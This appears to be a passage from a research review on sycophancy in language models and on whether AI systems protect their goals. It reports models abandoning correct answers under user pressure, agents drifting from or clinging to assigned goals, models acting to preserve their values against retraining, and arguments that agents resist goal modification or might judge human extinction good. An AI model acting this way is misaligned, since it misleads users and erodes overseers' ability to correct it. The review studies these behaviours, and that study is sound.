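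Later studies disagreed about whether base models are sycophantic. Wei and colleagues at Google found the same sycophancy in large base models in 2023, and more of it after training on example conversations, without any reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist ran one of the Perez tests on OpenAI's older models and found little or no sycophancy in the base models. A model trained by reinforcement learning was strongly sycophantic, but so was a model trained on examples, to the same degree. Earlier models trained on examples were not. nostalgebraist concludes that the choice of examples mattered more than the training method.

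The source of the susceptibility is harder to identify in newer base models. A commenter on "the void" points out that text collected after about 2023 contains a great deal of ChatGPT's output. A base model that plays a chatbot today may be agreeable because ChatGPT was, and RLHF may have made ChatGPT agreeable. Pre-training would then pass on the effects of another model's post-training. This problem affects every recent result on base models, but not those from 2022.

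Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example replies. Preference training then teaches it to favour replies that raters chose over ones they rejected. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy with three tests. The opinion test comes from Perez. The rebuttal test counts how often a model gives up a correct answer in mathematics or medicine when a user contradicts it. The social test counts replies to personal questions that soothe the user, avoid direct advice or accept a doubtful premise. The table shows the score on each test averaged over the three models, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

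| Test | Base model | After example replies | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Rebuttal | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Social | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues also found a direction in each model's activations associated with agreeing, and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. In every model, the four datasets that activated it most strongly were all collections of example replies. Yang and colleagues don't claim that this proves causation.

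The paper's main figure, that models have at least 85% of their final sycophancy after learning from examples, is too high. The opinion test has two options, so a model that ignored the user would still agree with them about half the time. Counting only agreement above 50%, the base models had about half of the final amount, learning from examples added a third, and the later stages added the remaining sixth. In OLMo 3, the biggest jump came after preference training, in a last stage that rewards answers that can be checked, so rater approval is unlikely to explain it.

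The falling scores on the rebuttal test are also misleading, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. How often a model changes its answer depends on how much the user's claim moves it and on how firmly it held the answer. They measure firmness as a gap:

gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

The push of a user's claim is how much it lowers the model's log-odds for its own answer over the user's. Suppose a claim cuts those odds by a factor of four. A model that favoured its own answer by 8 to 1 still favours it by 2 to 1, while one that started at 2 to 1 ends at 1 to 2 and changes its answer, even though the claim pushed both equally. Post-training makes models favour their own answers more strongly, so a finished model can change its answer less often than its base model while giving the user's claim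 just as much weight.

Yao and colleagues measured both quantities in 13 versions of small open models, using multiple-choice questions of fact. When the prompt included a claim about the answer, every base model moved towards it, and moved more if the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. The post-trained models ranked sources in the same order. When the user objected to an answer without giving a reason or an alternative, base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained version gave up its answer more often than its base model did, at every level of firmness. When the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firm answers nearly as readily as weakly held ones.

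This separates two kinds of susceptibility. The models learned in pre-training to weigh a claim by its source, which is a sensible way to treat evidence. Dropping a firm answer because someone objects comes from post-training. The two studies seem to conflict because Yang's base models gave up correct answers two-thirds of the time. But Yang's simulated users also offered wrong answers, reasons and citations, which base models would treat as evidence. Base models are also unreliable at mathematics and may have lost some correct answers by chance. Other work that Yao and colleagues review still conflicts with their findings, including one group's result that small base models abandon their answers about half the time after a bare challenge.

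### Training against it

If preference training caused the susceptibility, removing or changing that training should fix it. Several kinds of further training reduce susceptibility, but this is weak evidence about its origin, because training can suppress a habit wherever it came from.

Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy by further training models on synthetic examples in which a user states an opinion about a claim but the right answer doesn't depend on that opinion. *Mitigating Sycophancy in Decoder-Only Transformer Architectures* (2024) treats this method as a remedy for sycophancy that RLHF caused. But the models in which Wei and colleagues found sycophancy had not been through RLHF, so the method works on sycophancy that has some other source.

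Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal showed in 2024 that models trained only to resist persuasion became worse at accepting good corrections, while models trained only to accept persuasion became worse at resisting bad arguments. Their remedy, persuasion-balanced training, uses dialogues between models in which giving way is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Tan and colleagues used the same idea in their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. A*STAR reports that their balanced training raised the model's accuracy after misleading arguments from 4.21% to 76.54%. Those figures match the results on safety questions, where accuracy rose much more than on knowledge questions.

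Nancy Chen, who worked on that study, thinks the newer open models in it were more sycophantic because they were trained to be helpful and user-friendly. Developers have since used training to reduce sycophancy as well. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes scoring replies for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward. Such training hasn't solved the problem across the industry, and recent models from four companies still abandoned true claims when a user kept disagreeing.

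Changing one training stage while keeping the others the same would give better evidence about causes. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind on a related subject, in which Tice and colleagues added descriptions of AI systems behaving badly to a model's pre-training text, and the finished assistant behaved worse. Adding descriptions of good behaviour made it behave better. To study persuasion, researchers could reduce the number of arguments in the pre-training text that end in a concession, then put the model through the usual post-training. If the finished model gave way as easily as one trained on the original text, imitation of human concessions would explain little of its susceptibility.

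Researchers could also test the persona selection model by rewarding agreement only in conversations where the user has asked for it, for example by requesting a supportive friend for a role-play. If training works through what the examples imply about the character, the language model shouldn't become more agreeable elsewhere. If training simply strengthens whatever earns a reward, agreement should increase in other conversations too.

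### How much each explanation carries

Models' tendency to treat their context as evidence probably explains the most about why their stated values shift. It accounts for how large the shifts are and why they disappear in a new chat, and it needs no special training, since base models already move towards claims in their prompts. It doesn't explain why an expert's claim counts for more than a stranger's. Models must have learned that from human text, so imitation explains which influences work, but it explains less about how strongly they work, because models and people weigh several cues differently.

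Post-training explains most of the yielding. In the small open models, learning from example replies contributed more to it than preference training did, so developers' choice of examples matters at least as much as what raters like. Commercial models may be different, because their developers can use much more reinforcement learning and can use the approval of millions of users as a reward, as the GPT-4o update showed.

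These shares are least certain for moral questions, because Yao and colleagues tested facts and the opinion test records agreement but not whether the model changed its answer. If a developer stopped rewarding agreement, the model would probably keep its verdict on the nurse when a user merely objects. It could still change that verdict over twenty turns of argument, because the conversation would still be its best evidence of what comes next.

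## What easily changed stated values imply for arguments about stable goals

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI depend on the expectation that a capable system will keep whatever goals it starts with. Language models look like a counterexample because they readily change their stated positions. Whether they are one depends on the reasons for expecting stable goals.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

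Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function is a rule that scores every outcome by how desirable it is. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a paper on his website, gives the example of a chess robot that would resist an attempt to make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

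Let U be the goal an agent has now and V a proposed replacement. Then

E[ U | it later pursues U ] ≥ E[ U | it later pursues V ]

where E is the expected value. The agent scores both futures by U, because that is the goal it has when it chooses. A later self that pursues U will do whatever serves U best, so the left side can't be smaller. Suppose a book-loving agent would save 1,000 books if it stayed as it is and 100 if it switched to collecting coins. By its present standard, the switch costs 900 books. How much it would value the coins afterwards doesn't affect the decision.

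The inequality assumes that a goal matters only through the actions it leads to, and most of the known exceptions violate that assumption. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a lecture transcript, describes an agent that adds a taste for costly revenge to its goals and lets its rivals see this, which deters them from harming it. An agent might also delete part of a goal that takes up too much storage. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) adds agents with goals about their own goals, such as becoming the type of agent that acts from compassion. Pressure can also lead an agent to change its goals. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might prefer altered goals to destruction. In all of these cases, the agent changes its goals without anyone convincing it that they were wrong.

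The philosopher Bostrom uses the term "goal-content integrity" for an agent's tendency to protect its goals, and he combines this idea with the orthogonality thesis. He applies goal-content integrity only to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, since a sensible agent changes its intermediate goals whenever it learns something useful. The orthogonality thesis is only that almost any combination of intelligence and final goal is possible in principle, and Bostrom says that giving a system a particular goal might still be hard in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who warn about AI replace this claim about possibility with a stronger one and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI.

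A model that a user can argue into almost any position fits the orthogonality thesis, because its intelligence doesn't tie it to particular positions. It would count against goal-content integrity, though. The orthogonality thesis would be harder to defend if intelligent systems that started with very different goals kept arriving at the same ones after thinking them over.

### Beings that reconsider their goals

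Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the standard argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. A system that escapes human control would need general intelligence, meaning more of the human kind. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal. People, who have general intelligence, weigh their goals against each other and sometimes revise them on ethical grounds. Even someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to doubt the point of it, so Müller and Cannon see no reason why a more intelligent system couldn't do the same.

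Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. On the standard picture, it can work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it supposedly can't think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think beyond the game to bribery and power supplies couldn't also think that.

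Bostrom argues that a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty lets people grasp moral truths, if there are any. He also thinks that human minds are a small cluster in the space of possible minds, which makes the human habit of revising goals poor evidence about minds in general. It is better evidence about systems trained on human writing. Bostrom allows that a digital mind copied from a person's brain might inherit that person's motives, though he warns that the copying could corrupt them. A language model isn't a copy of anyone, but it has learned from many people's accounts of changing their minds.

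### An argument from language models

Adding the experiments on models to the reply from human reflection gives this argument:

1. People change their final goals when they are given good reasons.
2. Language models trained on human text change theirs in the same way.
3. More capable AI systems will resemble these models in this respect.
4. Therefore, a highly capable AI system may revise its final goals in response to reasons instead of protecting them.

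We would need cases in which reasons changed something a person valued for its own sake to support the claim about people. Persuasion experiments show that reasons can change people's minds, but mostly on subjects like the flat tax, where people can change their view of a policy and keep the values behind it. Religious conversion does change people's goals, but the best evidence suggests that friendships and intensive contact cause it more than arguments do. Müller and Cannon don't mention conversion and rely instead on ethical reflection, moral progress and people's ability to contemplate a transformed life, such as a vampire's.

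Bostrom points out that people often don't know exactly what their final values are, so an apparent change may be a discovery. Someone who comes to think that the nurse should lie to the dying man may always have cared more about sparing him than about honesty. Bostrom accepts that real changes happen too. Someone who doesn't particularly like children now might decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake. Even that choice could serve an older goal, such as becoming a parent. It seems very likely that people revise what they live for after thinking about it, but the randomised experiments have hardly tested this.

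To show that reasons can change a model's final goals, an experiment would have to show that the model has something like a final goal, that this goal changed along with its answers, and that reasons caused the change. No experiment has shown all three. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, arguments changed most of GPT-5's stated choices, but the changes in its actions were hard to tell from ordinary variation. Fine-tuning on insecure code changed models' behavior across many subjects, but the training didn't give them reasons to change.

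The prediction about more capable systems depends on how models change as they grow, and one trend points the other way. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to remove their own inconsistencies, because inconsistent agents waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying for trips and never be better off. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models almost never had such circular preferences, so in this respect models become more like the agents in Omohundro's argument as they grow. But those models were only choosing between two written options, and having consistent preferences doesn't mean a model would protect them from change.

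### Goal drift in simulated agents

Simulations that give a model a job provide better evidence about conduct. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, act as portfolio managers at a fictional firm. The models had a standing instruction either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. For 30 simulated quarters, they received news articles and emails in favour of the opposite goal, though none directly ordered a change.

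Arike and colleagues call movement away from an assigned goal "goal drift" and measure it with

GD = φ_baseline − φ_pressure

where φ is the share of the available money that the agent invests in stocks that fit its assigned goal. If an agent invests 80% that way when nobody presses it and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. Agents told to maximise profit drifted by 0.51 to 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions by 0.25 to 0.37. Money that an agent saved instead of investing also counted as drift, so not all of it went to the rival goal. When the instruction added that this was the agent's "one and only goal", drift nearly disappeared.

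In a harder version, the agent first pursued the rival goal as a temporary step and then had to return to its main one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from its main goal after 16 quarters of the temporary one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its main goal even after 64 quarters, and in 240 runs it never put new money into the wrong stocks, though in the most difficult conditions it was a little slow to sell the ones it already held.

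To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, which produced much less drift. They then restored the messages sent to the agent but replaced its own replies with random strings, and drift rose as the examples accumulated. They infer that agents copy the pattern of behaviour in their context, but they call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations could be due to chance. An agent that copies gibberish also scores as fully drifted on this test, even though it hasn't adopted another goal.

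In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading task with newer models and a more explicit instruction. Every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal for 30 quarters with only minor fluctuations, which supports the objection that better models will be steadier. But when the newer models took over a portfolio and transcript from a GPT-4o mini that had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Models that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 stayed resilient throughout the experiments. How readily a model followed its standing instruction over a contradictory user message didn't predict how well it resisted drift.

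Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini followed its goal consistently only when the prompt spelled out that the whole budget, including stocks it already held, had to serve that goal.

Menon and colleagues also had an agent maximise profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote its standing instruction so that it had to minimise emissions. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. Copying the earlier transcript explains this just as well as an attempt to guard the goal. Copying can make a model abandon its assigned goal after it inherits a bad transcript, or keep an outdated goal after its instructions change. Neither result requires the model to have predicted what would happen to its goal.

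These goals also came from the prompt, and goals given there are probably the easiest to dislodge. While designing their messages, Arike and colleagues noticed that appeals to being helpful, harmless or honest worked best, for example an email arguing that higher profits would help pension funds. Post-training aims to give models these same values, so an agent that gives up an assigned goal in response to such appeals may be keeping a deeper one. Agents drifted further from profit goals than from emissions goals, which fits this reading, although Arike and colleagues say that differences between the two sets of messages could also explain it. They cite evidence that some models, without being told to, have acted to preserve their values when developers tried to train them differently.

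### Changed words, changed goals and reflection

In the trading task, agents' stated goals mostly matched their behavior, which is some evidence against critics of the argument from models who might say that only the words changed. When Arike and colleagues asked the agents to state their goal at the end, GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, named one that departed from its instructions in a large majority of runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. This gives only limited reason to take an agent's account of itself seriously, because the record of its trades was still in its context and it could have given the same answer by describing what it had just done. In Menon and colleagues' experiments, however, several models identified the right goal and still kept the wrong stocks.

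Another objection is that a system that moves whichever way someone pushes it is pliable rather than reflective. Drift occurred both towards profit and towards emissions, and GPT-4o's view of Putin followed the essay in either direction. Moving both ways isn't itself a fault. A good judge sometimes rules for the prosecution and sometimes for the defence, and people's opinions also follow the op-ed they have read. But good reasons should move a reflective system more than bad ones do. On Tan and colleagues' factual questions, adding evidence helped the false side about as much as the true one in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so the objection holds for those models. Nobody has made this comparison on moral questions, and doing so would require some agreement about which reasons are good.

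If the assistant is a character that the network portrays, an argument might change the character without changing the network. The usual reply is that the character's goals are the ones that matter, because they determine what the system does. That is enough for a user who wants immediate advice, but anyone theorizing about which goals last for years has to specify whether they mean the character's goals or the network's.

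### The network, the character and the conversation

Marks and colleagues attribute goals more readily to the character a network portrays than to the network itself. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a network on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the network answered in German, though its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. If a habit can belong to one of the many characters a network can portray, perhaps a goal can too.

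Bostrom considers software agents that copy themselves, exchange memories and change personality. He suggests counting them by their final values, as "teleological threads", instead of by their bodies or memories. Keeping the same goal would then be a large part of surviving. This has the odd implication that if a user in the chat about the nurse argues the assistant out of putting honesty first, one thread has ended and another has begun, but no agent has changed its mind. Thousands of other chats continue the first thread.

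| Whose goals | What arguing in one chat does to them | Reason to resist |
|---|---|---|
| The network's, if it has any | Nothing, because the weights stay fixed | None from this chat |
| The assistant character's | Changes how one chat portrays it | Weak, because other chats continue as before |
| One conversation's | Can change them completely | Weak if the conversation will soon end |

The last column follows from Omohundro's own argument. Changing its goal hurts an agent only through the actions it takes afterward. Suppose that, judged by its present goal, each future action is worth 1 if the agent keeps that goal and 0.1 if it gives it up. With n actions to come, the agent loses 0.9n by changing, which is 0.9 for an assistant with only its final answer left to give and 9,000 for an agent with 10,000 decisions ahead of it. Short chatbot conversations are therefore a poor test of whether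 capable agents protect their goals. Agents that run for weeks and keep notes between sessions would be a much better test, because n is large and a changed goal can last.

Researchers still disagree about whether the network has goals of its own. If it does, we can learn little about those goals from evidence that users can persuade the assistant.

### Correction and corruption

Easily changed values may be good news. Developers will probably make mistakes about what values to give a system, and a system that responds to reasons could recognise a mistake when someone explained it. Menon and colleagues make the related point that agents that strongly resist drift may be harder to correct and could pursue a deceptive goal for longer.

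One worry about easily changed values is that a user who can correct a bad value can also remove a good one. In Omohundro's lecture, a book-loving agent takes a suggestion from a malicious arsonist and ends up with the goal of burning books. He offers this as a reason for an agent to make its goals explicit and protect them. A developer worried about such manipulation would want the same protection, but would then have to get the original goals right.

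Researchers' measures of goal drift count changes for the better as well as for the worse. Menon and colleagues simulated an emergency room and instructed an agent to put insured patients first. Patient deaths and messages from administrators then pushed it to treat the sickest first. An agent that switched counted as having drifted, though most people would say it had improved.

Reflection wouldn't guarantee the hopeful outcome either, because a system that follows reasons could reach conclusions its makers would never accept. Müller and Cannon, who think that a general intelligence could reconsider its goals, say there are some arguments for the view that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might come to hold it. They don't advocate this view, and they add that acting on it might not involve harming anyone.

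An experiment could help decide between the two readings by testing persuasion in both directions. Researchers would take a model with ordinary values and a copy that fine-tuning had made misaligned, so that it claimed, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. The same persuaders would argue with each model for the same number of turns, trying to bring it to the other's view. If 60% of the misaligned model's answers changed and only 20% of the ordinary model's did, the 40-point difference would be evidence for the hopeful reading.

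The difference would need a control. A few training examples can return a misaligned model to normal, so it may slip back towards its earlier character after even slight prompting. The persuaders would therefore also have to assert each view without giving reasons. If this produced the same 40-point difference, reasons would have contributed nothing to it. Rates of 60% in both directions would favour the worried reading, especially if they rose with the persuader's skill or persistence whichever side it argued. If both rates stayed near zero, even in agents with weeks of work ahead of them, the models would be keeping good and bad values alike, as Omohundro expected.
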